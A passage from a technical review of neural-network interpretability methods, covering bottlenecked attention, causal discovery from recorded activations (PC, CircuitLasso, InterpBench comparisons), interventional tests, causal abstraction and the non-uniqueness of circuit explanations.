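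Murphy trained the models on 100 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The middle rows of the table give approximate accuracies.

| What attention can transmit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the model has no attention | 69.2% |
| About 1 nat for every ten patches | 70–71% |
| About 1 nat per patch | 72–73% |
| Any amount at no cost, but through the bottlenecks | about 77% |
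| Any amount, with no bottlenecks | 78.2% |

Reducing communication to about 1 nat per patch therefore removes 5 or 6 percentage points, more than half of what attention adds.

At the largest penalty on transmitted information that Murphy analyses, $\beta = 10$, only one of the 36 heads still transmits anything, and 99% of patches receive a message of less than half a nat. The message is effectively a single positive or negative number, so Murphy could look at the patches that received the most extreme values. The patches with strongly negative values belonged to a repeated pattern.

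To test this interpretation, Murphy took a random patch from each of 1,024 pictures and pasted 4, 16 or 64 copies of it elsewhere in the same picture. The message moved further in the negative direction as the number of copies increased. Models trained from two other random starting points also developed a head that appeared to respond to repetition. The interpretation comes closer to an explanation than a flow in bits does, because it identifies what the message is about and leads to a prediction that an intervention can test.

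Interpretation becomes harder as $\beta$ falls. Four heads are active at $\beta = 4$, fourteen at $\beta = 1$ and all 36 at $\beta = 0.01$. One of the four heads at $\beta = 4$ responded to pasted copies in the same way, but another showed no systematic response. *Transformers as Communication Systems*, a later version of the work, extends the method to models that learn image representations without labels.

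The method doesn't explain a network already trained without bottlenecks. Training with bottlenecks produces different weights, and a head that detects repetition in the restricted model may have no counterpart in the ordinary one. Even within Murphy's series of models, the four active heads at $\beta = 4$ had few strong similarities to the fourteen at $\beta = 1$. Other researchers have inserted bottlenecks into finished networks, but Murphy objects that this tests a network under disturbances that were absent from its training, so the result may not reflect how it normally works. Training with bottlenecks avoids that mismatch but requires a separate model for each value of $\beta$. Murphy also acknowledges a wide gap between the sparse models that are easy to analyse and the models that approach full accuracy, in which communication is dense.

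## Recovering a causal graph from recorded activations

The measures described so far put numbers on the connections in a known diagram. When the diagram is unknown, a causal discovery algorithm can infer which variables directly influence which from a table of recorded values, with one column per variable. Scientists use causal discovery when experiments would be too expensive or impossible. A trained network's full diagram is already available but too dense to follow, so the aim is to find a smaller graph of the connections that matter for a task.

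### Two families of algorithms

One family of methods tests for conditional independence, and its standard example is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. PC starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes the link between any two that are independent, then between any two that are independent given a third variable, then given two others, and so on.

The remaining links have no direction yet. PC can orient some of them using a pattern that the AND gate illustrates. The gate's inputs $X$ and $Z$ are independent, but if the output $Y$ is 0 and $X$ is 1, then $Z$ must be 0. When two unlinked variables become dependent only given a third, PC infers that both cause the third. Other patterns are ambiguous. If $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$, the graph could be $X\to Y\to Z$ or the same chain reversed, or $Y$ could cause both. *From Statistical to Causal Learning*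 (2022) calls this a fundamental limitation, because many graphs can imply the same independences.

The other family fits equations. It writes each variable as a weighted sum of the others plus noise, and looks for weights that predict well although most of them are zero:

$$\min_A\ \|X - A^\top X\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{i,j}|A_{ij}|\quad\text{with no loops among the arrows.}$$

Here $X$ contains the recordings, and a nonzero $A_{ij}$ represents an arrow from variable $i$ to variable $j$. Raising $\lambda$ forces more of the weak weights to exactly zero. To rule out loops, researchers often add the penalty $\mathrm{tr}(e^{A\circ A}) - N$, where $A\circ A$ contains the squared weights and $N$ is the number of variables. The penalty sums contributions from loops of every length and is zero only if the graph has no loops.

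### Assumptions in a deterministic network

Both families need assumptions to get from statistics to causes, and a trained network violates most of them.

| Assumption | In a trained network |
|---|---|
| No hidden common causes | Fails when the analyst omits components, since all units depend on the same input |
| Each variable has its own independent noise | Fails, since the input determines every activation |
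| Variables are independent only where the wiring implies it ("faithfulness") | Fails for exact functions, XOR and effects that cancel |
| Effects are linear (in most equation-fitting methods) | Fails in most layers |
| No loops | Holds within a single pass |

The lack of noise matters most. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) explains why exact functions mislead PC. Suppose the true graph is $X\to Y\to Z$ and $Y$ is an exact function of $X$. Once $X$ is known, $Y$ gives no further information about $Z$, so PC wrongly removes the link between $Y$ and $Z$. PC also correctly removes the link between $X$ and $Z$, which leaves $Z$ connected to nothing.

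In the chain of exact copies from the earlier examples, any two of the bits are independent given the third. The PC algorithm removes links until it has no other linked variable to condition on. Only one link survives, and the order of the tests determines which. The same problem affects whole layers, because once an analyst conditions on every activation in one layer, each unit in the next layer is constant and therefore independent of everything.

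*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists XOR-type connections and cancelling paths as further violations of faithfulness. Every pair of variables in an XOR gate is independent, so PC removes all the links in its first round. Paths cancel if, for example, $Y = 2X$ plus noise and $Z = 3Y - 6X$ plus noise. The effect of $X$ through $Y$ exactly offsets its direct effect, so $X$ and $Z$ are uncorrelated. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023) describes such cases as very rare. They may be less rare in a trained network, where a later layer could learn to subtract what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream.

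*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several attempts to adapt causal discovery to variables that are exact functions of others. One method removes every variable that others determine, which in a trained network would leave only the inputs. Other methods detect exact relations with extra tests, but they still recover only a set of possible graphs and don't account for hidden common causes.

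A network's layers run in a fixed order, so every arrow in the graph must point from an earlier component to a later one. This settles the arrows' directions, usually the hardest part, and rules out loops. The analyst only has to choose which earlier components predict each later one. But the order doesn't show which of these predictors are causes. In the twin arrangement, $X$ and $W$ both come before $Y$ and predict it equally well, although only $W$ is connected to it.

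### Early graphs of concepts and words

In 2018 Harradon and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress an image classifier's activations into concepts that people could recognise. They then built a Bayesian causal model with these concepts as variables and used it to find which concepts most influenced the classification.

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, derived a graph from attention instead. Its nodes are the tokens of a single input. Each row of the attention matrix $A$ gives the weight of every token in one token's output. Rohekar and colleagues use $AA^\top$ as the covariance of the outputs, so two tokens count as related if they attend to the same tokens. They calculate partial correlations from this matrix and pass them to a relative of PC that allows for hidden common causes. The covariance formula assumes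 that different tokens contribute uncorrelated vectors, which is doubtful for words in the same sentence. The method also assumes faithfulness.

Rohekar and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. For each review, they used the graph to find a small set of tokens that would change the label if masked. For reviews of 60 tokens, the set contained 3.5 tokens on average, compared with 6.4 and 13.1 for two methods that use attention weights directly. In one negative review, their method chose "bad" and "but", while the other methods paired "bad" with "pizza" or "cinema". The masking results show that the chosen tokens matter to the classifier. But the researchers had no known graph to compare theirs with, and a graph of words doesn't show which parts of the network produce the label.

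More recent attempts use features from a sparse autoencoder as variables. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active on any input. A feature is more likely than a neuron to have one readable meaning, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) fitted sparse equations to 64 such features from layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019. Separate fits for three sets of reasoning questions produced graphs with 226 to 260 arrows. But all the features describe activations that the network computes at the same stage, so no feature can affect another within that layer. The arrows can only reflect what the features share from earlier layers.

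The test Meherab and colleagues ran couldn't reveal this problem. They set each of the 20 features with the most outgoing arrows to zero and measured the change in the other features, then did the same for 20 random features. On average, the chosen features had 5.7 times the effect of the random ones. But the researchers calculated these effects from their fitted equations rather than by rerunning GPT-2, and in those equations a feature with no outgoing arrows has no effect by construction. They acknowledge that many of the random features had no outgoing arrows, and that many of the ratios therefore reached their cap of 10.

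### CircuitLasso

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) take edge directions from the layer order instead of learning them. Their method, CircuitLasso, minimises the same objective as other equation-fitting methods, but fixes $A_{ij}$ at zero unless component $i$ comes before component $j$ in the network's computation. Attention comes before the MLP within a layer, and components at the same stage can't be linked.

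Loops are then impossible, and the problem splits into separate regressions, each predicting one later component from everything before it. Regression with this penalty on the weights' absolute values is called the lasso. CircuitLasso records the activations for each prompt once, averages them over the prompt's tokens, and fits the regressions. It needs no interventions or gradients.

Fixing the order also avoids a known weakness of equation fitting. In some artificial test data, variances grow along the causal order, so an algorithm can get the directions right just by sorting the variables by variance. CircuitLasso can't benefit from this because it never estimates directions.

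Identifiability theorems give the conditions under which data determine the true graph. Yin and colleagues explicitly don't rely on these theorems, because the necessary assumptions hold only approximately. The residual stream carries information past the components in the model, and attention and the MLPs are nonlinear. The "noise" in their equations is the error from approximating an exact nonlinear function with a linear one. They therefore claim to recover only a "dependency skeleton", a sparse map of the strongest dependencies, and warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects.

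They argue that where one component really affects another, the regression weight will generally not be zero. This argument addresses missed connections, but it doesn't limit how often the regression assigns weight to a component that has no effect. Testing for these false connections requires networks whose circuits are known.

### Tests on planted circuits

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers for this purpose. Most start from a short program, such as one that computes the fraction of earlier tokens that match a given one. They assigned each step of the program to a component of a new transformer and trained the transformer with repeated activation patching. After each patch, they made the matching replacement in the program and penalised any difference between the two outputs. They also patched the components that have no role in the program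 and penalised any change in the output. They trained the main 16 models until both checks succeeded every time on validation data.

Yin and colleagues scored the recovered graphs by structural Hamming distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph into another. Suppose the true circuit has the connections A→B, B→C and A→D, and a method reports A→B, B→C and C→D. The method missed A→D and added C→D, so the distance is 2. A method that reported no connections would have a distance of 3, only slightly worse, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the circuit.

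The experiments compared CircuitLasso with two versions of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of activation patching on every connection at once. The plain version uses the gradient at one point, and the version with integrated gradients averages it over several points between two inputs. The tests covered the 16 main program tasks and a simplified version of indirect object identification, where a model must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. The table's second column and first row are derived from the results for individual tasks.

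| Method | Mean distance, all 17 tasks | Mean distance, 16 program tasks | True connections found, average per program task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting no connections | not given | 3.31 | 0% | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 3.61 | 3.08 | 30% | 33.7 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients | 2.98 | 2.19 | 49% | 49.1 |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 2.35 | 40% | 16.3 |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear version | 2.84 | 2.06 | not given | about 60 |

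CircuitLasso is about as accurate as the better version of attribution patching and three times as fast. But none of the methods is much more accurate than an empty graph. The 16 program circuits contain only 53 connections in total, and nine of the circuits have just two each. Missed connections made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors on these tasks, and in four tasks it found none of the true connections. About three in four of the connections it reported were correct.

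The averages also imply that plain attribution patching, the worst method overall, did best on the task with names, which is the only task that resembles ordinary language use. It made about 12 errors there, while CircuitLasso made about 16. Yin and colleagues describe their results as comparable and don't claim statistical equivalence.

The way InterpBench trains its models gives CircuitLasso two advantages in this comparison. First, according to Gupta and colleagues, the penalty on unused components makes them constant on the task's inputs. A constant can't predict anything, so a regression will rarely mistake one of these components for a cause. In an ordinary network, unused components still vary with the input and can correlate with the ones that matter. Second, the training leaves very small gradients, which Gupta and colleagues suggest is one reason plain attribution patching performs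 poorly.

In Gupta and colleagues' own tests, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) did best overall, although attribution patching with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from it. ACDC removes connections one at a time and checks how each removal affects the output. Yin and colleagues didn't include it, so their comparison has no method that actually intervenes on each connection.

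The planted circuits may not be entirely correct either. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of patching them, some components outside the circuits affected the output. They suggest that either the circuits are slightly wrong or setting activations to zero is unreliable.

These transformers are tiny, and each performs one task, while a language model performs many tasks with the same components. Gupta and colleagues therefore regard the benchmark as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on it won't give faithful results on large models. Finding 40% of the connections is thus a poor result for a method meant for language models. A higher score would show only that a method works when most of the network is inactive.

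### A graph of features in GPT-2

The saving in time matters more for sparse autoencoder features because there are so many of them. GPT-2 small has 768 activations per token at each layer, but the autoencoders Yin and colleagues used turn these into 32,768 features. That makes more than a billion possible connections between each pair of neighbouring layers, too many to test one by one.

Yin and colleagues fitted the regressions to 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or unacceptable. The graph ends in these human judgements rather than in GPT-2's output, so its last step is a linear classifier trained on GPT-2's features. The classifier was right on 72.8% of new sentences with the best penalty, and on 69.1% with a penalty so strong that almost no features remained. The features that Yin and colleagues trace back through the network therefore add little to the prediction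 they are supposed to explain.

They labelled each feature by looking at the tokens that activated it most across many sentences. One feature in layer 12 responded to words ending in "-self", and replacing "himself" with "him" reduced its activation from 1.35 to 0. They then found the features in the previous layer with the largest weights, labelled those, and repeated the process.

"-self" appeared in a chain of features from layer 8 to layer 12, though the layer 11 feature kept only "himself". This persistence is unsurprising because the residual stream carries information forward. The published graph shows a route chosen because people could interpret it, so it doesn't indicate how interpretable a typical route would be.

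The graph includes an arrow from a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the two ideas often appear in the same sentence. One example from the data is "He said that himself was hungry." Averaging over tokens makes such links more likely because it discards word order, so two words anywhere in a sentence can make their features rise together.

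Calling the link spurious is reasonable, but that judgement is based on what the features mean. One could test it by suppressing the hunger feature in layer 11 and checking whether the "-self" feature changes. Yin and colleagues similarly describe an arrow from hunger to eating as causal, and one from eating to hunger as seemingly anti-causal, because people feel hungry before they eat. But the order of events in the world doesn't determine the order in which a network processes words. A feature for food in layer 8 could well contribute to a feature for hunger in layer 9.

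#### Checks by ablation and debiasing

Yin and colleagues intervened on GPT-2 to check which features mattered. They removed the features outside the circuit and measured how much of the classifier's preference for one answer remained, then removed the features in the circuit instead. On both tests, CircuitLasso did about as well as SHIFT, a method that selects features by estimating the effects of intervening on them.

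This supports their choice of features but not the arrows between them. To test the arrows, Yin and colleagues set weights to zero in the fitted equations and recalculated the prediction, without changing anything inside GPT-2. The result shows which weights the equations depend on, but not whether GPT-2 uses the corresponding connections.

The second practical test was to predict people's professions from short biographies. In the training data, every professor was male and every nurse was female, whereas in the test data gender and profession were independent. A classifier trained on features from the model Gemma-2-9B reached only 70.8% accuracy on the test data. Yin and colleagues ranked the features by their weight in the classifier, picked out the gender-related ones by hand, and set them to zero. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, or to 96.9% if they also retrained the classifier. SHIFT reached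 77.1% and 96.0%, respectively. CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to select features for this model and SHIFT took 908, not counting the time people spent reading features.

This result is useful, but it doesn't test the graph, because the method used features from a single layer. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this, and attribute their small advantage in accuracy to using separate features rather than to learning a circuit. A simpler probe on the same kind of features reached 95.0%.

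### What intervening adds

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that recorded activations generally don't determine what an intervention will do. If the recordings never vary in some direction, two networks can agree on all of them and still respond differently to a change in that direction. The recordings are then compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

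In the simplest example, two activations are always equal, and the output copies the second and ignores the first. Regressing the output on the first gives a weight of 1, but changing the first alone has no effect on the output. A lasso that uses both activations can give all the weight to either one or split it between them. These solutions fit equally well and have the same penalty, so the lasso can't identify the correct one, even with perfect data.

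They also measured the size of the mismatch in four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. They regressed the probability of the correct answer on one feature at a time, then steered the model slightly along that feature's direction. For the features with the largest regression weights, the typical weight was 130 to 400 times the actual response. CircuitLasso fits many features together, which should remove some of this exaggeration, but it can't tell exact duplicates apart.

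When Guo and colleagues deleted single features, the regressions predicted the direction of the effect in 17–35% of cases. The rate is below 50% because predictions of zero counted as wrong, and a regression on the last token predicts zero for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens. Gradients predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases. They require only one backward pass per prompt, so an analyst with the model's weights can get most of the benefit of intervening without testing each feature separately. The gradient approximation worked for moderate changes but failed for most features when Guo and colleagues raised their activations to five times the highest recorded value.

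In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) built Guo and colleagues' duplicate example into pairs of working transformers. The two transformers in each pair behave identically and each holds two copies of an intermediate result, but the later computation reads the first copy in one transformer and the second copy in the other. Changing the first copy produced the predicted change in the output in 64 of 64 cases in the transformer that reads it, and in none of 64 in the other. A recording of the two copies and the output would be the same for both transformers.

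#### Choosing what to change

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on individual neurons reveals a causal link from each one to every neuron downstream, which merely reproduces the network's architecture. To get a smaller graph, an analyst has to decide how large an effect must be to count as a link. Circuit-discovery methods usually choose a dataset for a task, score each connection by how much the output changes without it, and keep the highest-scoring connections. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), this procedure implicitly assumes that a single mechanism carries out the task. CircuitLasso makes the same assumption when it fits one graph to a whole dataset.

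Chen and colleagues look for operations instead of connections. An operation is a rule that turns one internal state into another, such as "find the requested field in the selected record". To test a proposed rule, they install a state in the network, let the rest of the computation run, and check whether the resulting state matches the rule's prediction. They compared 12 occurrences of operations in transformers compiled from known programs, and correctly judged whether the two operations were the same for all 66 pairs. A classifier based on which attention heads the occurrences shared was right for only 33 pairs. The same operation can use different heads, so a graph of connections could show different circuits for one operation.

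They then studied language models that answer questions about tables of people. For example, one prompt asks for the job of the first person, Alice, and another contains a different table and asks for Bob's city. Chen and colleagues copied the internal state from after the model selects Alice in the first run into the second run. The model then gave Alice's city from the second table. This happened every time in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B, and 83% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. The copied state therefore specifies which record to read, but not which field to look up or what the answer is.

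A state that works when researchers install it might still play no part in the model's normal processing. To check for this, Chen and colleagues took pairs of prompts with different answers and swapped only the small part of the activations that their operations use. In Qwen and Gemma, the answer switched in 89–99% of cases, compared with at most 0.6% when they swapped everything except that part.

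Chen and colleagues also connected operations found in separate tasks. In a new task, the model had to look up a sensor reading, add a correction and compare the result with a threshold. Linking the three operations gave the right answer 81% of the time in Qwen, compared with 33% when the model answered directly and 100% when it wrote out its reasoning. The linked operations were always right when the two compared values differed, but only 42% of the time when the values were equal. When the researchers made the first operation read a different sensor, the final answer changed as predicted in 99% of cases. CircuitLasso's arrows don't support such a prediction, because they show only that one component affects another, not what the new answer will be.

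The method requires more preparation than a regression. For the tables, Chen and colleagues designed prompts with two possible selections and four fields, then searched for the arrangement of internal states that best fitted this 2 × 4 layout. They acknowledge that their tasks are structured and that they studied only a few operations. Their approach is therefore better suited to testing for an already suspected computation than to finding an unexpected one in ordinary text.

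## Whether a map of flows explains what a network computes

Researchers with access to a trained network can set any activation to any value and rerun the model, so measuring influence from recordings seems unnecessarily indirect. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that only computing power limits what researchers can observe and change in such a system. Even with unlimited data, any measure that relies only on recordings and can always trace a message through a network must, in some networks, also mark connections that the message doesn't influence.

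### Reasons to measure flows anyway

One reason is the number of runs required. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) notes that exact patching takes one run per component per prompt. Suppose a model has 10,000 features and the analyst uses 100 prompts. Recording the features' activity takes 100 runs, one per prompt. Changing each feature in turn takes a million runs, each of which shows the total effect on everything downstream. Isolating the direct effect for each of the 50 million pairs of features could take 5 billion runs.

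Gradients also take little compute, and in Guo and colleagues' tests they predicted the effects of deletions far better than regressions on recordings did. A passive measure therefore has to improve on gradients in some way, not just take less compute than patching.

Flows could also help an analyst choose which interventions to run. The Stanford AI Lab's post describes an "astronomically large" set of possible matches between the steps of an algorithm and the parts of a network. In its three-number adder, a measure of each state's contribution might rule out one internal state, and a probe might identify another as the likely location of the partial sum, so the analyst patches only that one. A flow measure could narrow the search in the same way. A false link on the map would only waste a run, but a missed link is worse because the analyst never tests it, and pairwise measures miss every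 XOR.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, compared how well activations and a causal score guide interventions. They use gradients to compute the score, called a neuron's contribution, which combines how strongly an image activates the neuron with how strongly the neuron then affects the output. For each layer they studied in ResNet-50, an image classifier, they trained one sparse autoencoder on the contributions and another on the activations. Each autoencoder found groups of channels that tend to act together. For each of 1,000 classes, they took the best-matching group and either deleted its top channels or kept only those channels.

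Groups based on contributions needed fewer deletions than groups based on activations to remove the network's ability to recognise a class. For black widow spiders, deleting 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. The activation groups don't use transfer entropy, so a flow measure might do better. Still, the result suggests that an analyst who can compute gradients should use them when choosing what to delete.

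The best argument for recordings is that they describe the network as it normally runs. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) object in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* that an intervention compares the original network with a modified one. Even when a patched value comes from a real input, its combination with the other activations may never occur when the network runs normally. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* recounts a dispute over this. Makelov and colleagues warned that patching can activate "dormant pathways", which would misrepresent the mechanism the network relies on. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the network. Recordings can't activate a dormant pathway, and they can show whether a patched state resembles any that occurs naturally.

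Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, rejects interventions for different reasons, arguing that nobody can change one node of a deep network surgically because its value can't be disentangled from the values of all the others. This is wrong in software, where an analyst can overwrite one activation and hold any others fixed. Grimsley also argues that people couldn't take in a complete account of the causal relations among so many nodes. That objection is harder to answer, and it applies equally to a flow map with a number on every connection.

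### The amount of information and what it is about

Suppose a network reads two independent fair bits, $a$ and $b$. One hidden unit holds their sum and another holds the result of comparing them. The network outputs the values of both units.

| $a$ | $b$ | First unit: $a+b$ | Second unit: is $a$ less than, equal to or greater than $b$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | equal |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | less |
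| 1 | 0 | 1 | greater |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | equal |

Each unit takes one value half the time and two others a quarter of the time each, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Transfer entropy, arrow strength and Ay and Polani's information flow all assign 1.5 bits to each unit's connection to the output. The connections from the inputs don't distinguish the units either, because each input provides the same information to both. The two units match because the comparison is also a sum, shifted by a constant: $a-b$ equals $a+(1-b)$ minus 1. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on $b$ therefore swaps the units' roles, and measures of information don't depend on labels.

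M-information flow does separate them if the message is the sum, but the analyst has to think of using the sum. The first unit then carries 1.5 bits about the sum and the second carries 1 bit, since an unequal pair must add up to 1.

Patching also separates them. If the network runs on $a=1$, $b=0$ with the first unit's activation copied from a run on $a=1$, $b=1$, the output sum should change to 2 and the comparison should still be "$a$ is greater". Copying the second unit instead should leave the sum at 1 and change the comparison to "equal". This test also needs a hypothesis in advance, but it checks each unit's role as well as the information it holds.

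*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in attribution graphs of a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. These graphs show how strongly each feature influences later features and the output on one prompt. They measure attributions rather than bits, but serve the same purpose as a flow map. When a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", the model adds "Sally". The graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. Kamath and colleagues call this "not a useful explanation" because it doesn't show why the model attended to that word and not another.

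Kamath and colleagues broke each attention score into a sum over pairs of features, one from the position doing the attending and one from the position it attends to. They also recorded which heads carried each edge. The important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally" within those heads, the model stopped copying and predicted generic names for aunts.

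In another case, the model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Both times, features on the word "banana" feed strongly into the features that lead to the answer, but the signal passes through different heads depending on whether the colour fits the fruit. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads flipped the answer from yes to no. A map that merged the heads into a single edge would show a strong flow from "banana" in both cases, but it would not show the comparison between colour and fruit.

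### Testing a stated algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more detailed system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a theoretical foundation for research on the mechanisms inside networks. Geiger and colleagues use it to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm.

The analyst writes the algorithm as a causal model $H$, whose variables are its intermediate results. The network is a second causal model, $L$. A map $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map $\omega$ translates each intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that the maps cover,

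$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

In words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that developmental psychologists use. Someone sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs match, meaning that both contain identical objects or both contain different ones. A natural algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second, and compares the two results. In a small network built by hand for this task, two hidden ReLU units receive $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$. Both output 0 exactly when the first pair is identical, so checking whether the two outputs are equal gives the algorithm's first intermediate result.

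To test a trained network, researchers usually swap activations between runs, as in the three-number adder, and measure how often the output matches the algorithm's prediction. This rate is called the interchange intervention accuracy. The test requires an algorithm, a place in the network for each of its variables, and a rule for reading each variable's value. A flow map might help locate the variables, but it doesn't provide the algorithm or the rules for reading their values.

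A map of flows may not even suggest the right places to look. In earlier work, Geiger and others found no sets of whole units that played the role of the algorithm's variables in a network trained on the matching task. They found the variables only after rotating a layer's activation space, so that each variable corresponded to directions spread across many units. In such a network, a map of flows between single units would mix pieces of several variables.

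Geiger and colleagues also list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. Passive measures address the first condition, and interventional measures address the first two. The third requires a standard of correctness, which the size of an information flow does not provide. If a network labels two different faces as the same, an analyst can call a particular internal state mistaken only after deciding that the state's function is to record whether the faces match.

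### Several explanations for one network

A successful test of one algorithm doesn't rule out others. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then listed every circuit inside it. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly when run alone. Each had an average of 536 consistent ways to read its units as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The paper also started with just two candidate algorithms and found that both fitted the network, with 159 placements between them that passed every swap test.

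The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. A network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s also had many valid circuits, with 3,209 in its last few layers alone.

Part of this abundance comes from testing circuits in isolation. A circuit that computes XOR when the rest of the network is removed may contribute little to the intact network. Measuring flows in the intact network could therefore rank the candidate circuits, but it wouldn't show which of two interpretations of the same units is correct. The paper also discusses whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network can accept any explanation that lets them do so.

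Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under a few conditions, if analysts may use any reversible map to translate activations into variables, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The main conditions are that each layer's activations identify the input exactly and that each layer can still lead to every possible output. In outline, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and pick activations that produce the required answer, so the map, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm.

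Their experiments tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on choosing the right name to complete a sentence. With a complicated map, a simple algorithm for the task passed 100% of swap tests in models with random weights. Only the two largest models could learn the task. In the largest, an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, including long before the model could do the task. Maps restricted to rotations and reflections came close to that fit only once the model had finished training.

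The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. In the matching task, one deliberately odd algorithm stayed near 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was too small. In practice, a swap test is informative only if the analyst restricts the map. Analysts usually restrict it to linear maps, which assumes that networks store their variables along straight directions, but Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that don't.

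#### Different circuits, same mechanism

Non-uniqueness also affects how to interpret a difference between two maps. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied the inputs but kept the task fixed. In the task, the input contains a sequence of tokens and later repeats its beginning, and the model must supply the next token. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control that mixed tokens of different frequencies. They ran ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

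Connections found with one band also improved performance on the others, although the circuits looked specialised because they contained different connections and were larger for rare tokens. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands also worked. Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits, and that small differences in the inputs determine which one.

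As a check, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests did detect a difference in these models. The tests don't cover differences at the level of token positions or of features within a component.

When testing a circuit, many researchers keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including connections that the method rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A flow map that ranks connections needs the stricter test, because a test that keeps rejected connections can't show whether the ranking was right.

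#### One circuit, several mechanisms

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found the opposite problem when it looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using a mix of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The table shows how much of the model's performance each circuit preserved, where 1 means all of it.

| Inputs used to find the circuit | Addition | Objects in boxes |
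|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Objects in boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit combines two mechanisms, even though it is excellent by the usual standard. Of its connections, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither.

The same thing can happen within one task. The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants, such as active and passive versions of a sentence, across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits transferred, and in 7, neither did. For the box task in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object preserved 93% of performance on those questions but 27% on questions about the eighth.

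Averaged flow maps can also look the same for networks that work differently. If a network uses one route for half of its inputs and another for the rest, the average shows two routes of moderate strength. A network that uses both routes at moderate strength on every input could have the same map. Computing separate maps for groups of inputs would help, but Makou and colleagues' results show that different maps don't establish different mechanisms either. The direct check is to test each group's map on the other group's inputs.

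### Joint effects and backup components

Some components affect the output only in combination, and some take over when others fail. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied a known example in GPT-2. When the model completes a sentence with the right name, a group of attention heads called name movers copies the name to the output. If a researcher disables them, backup heads become active and do much of the copying.

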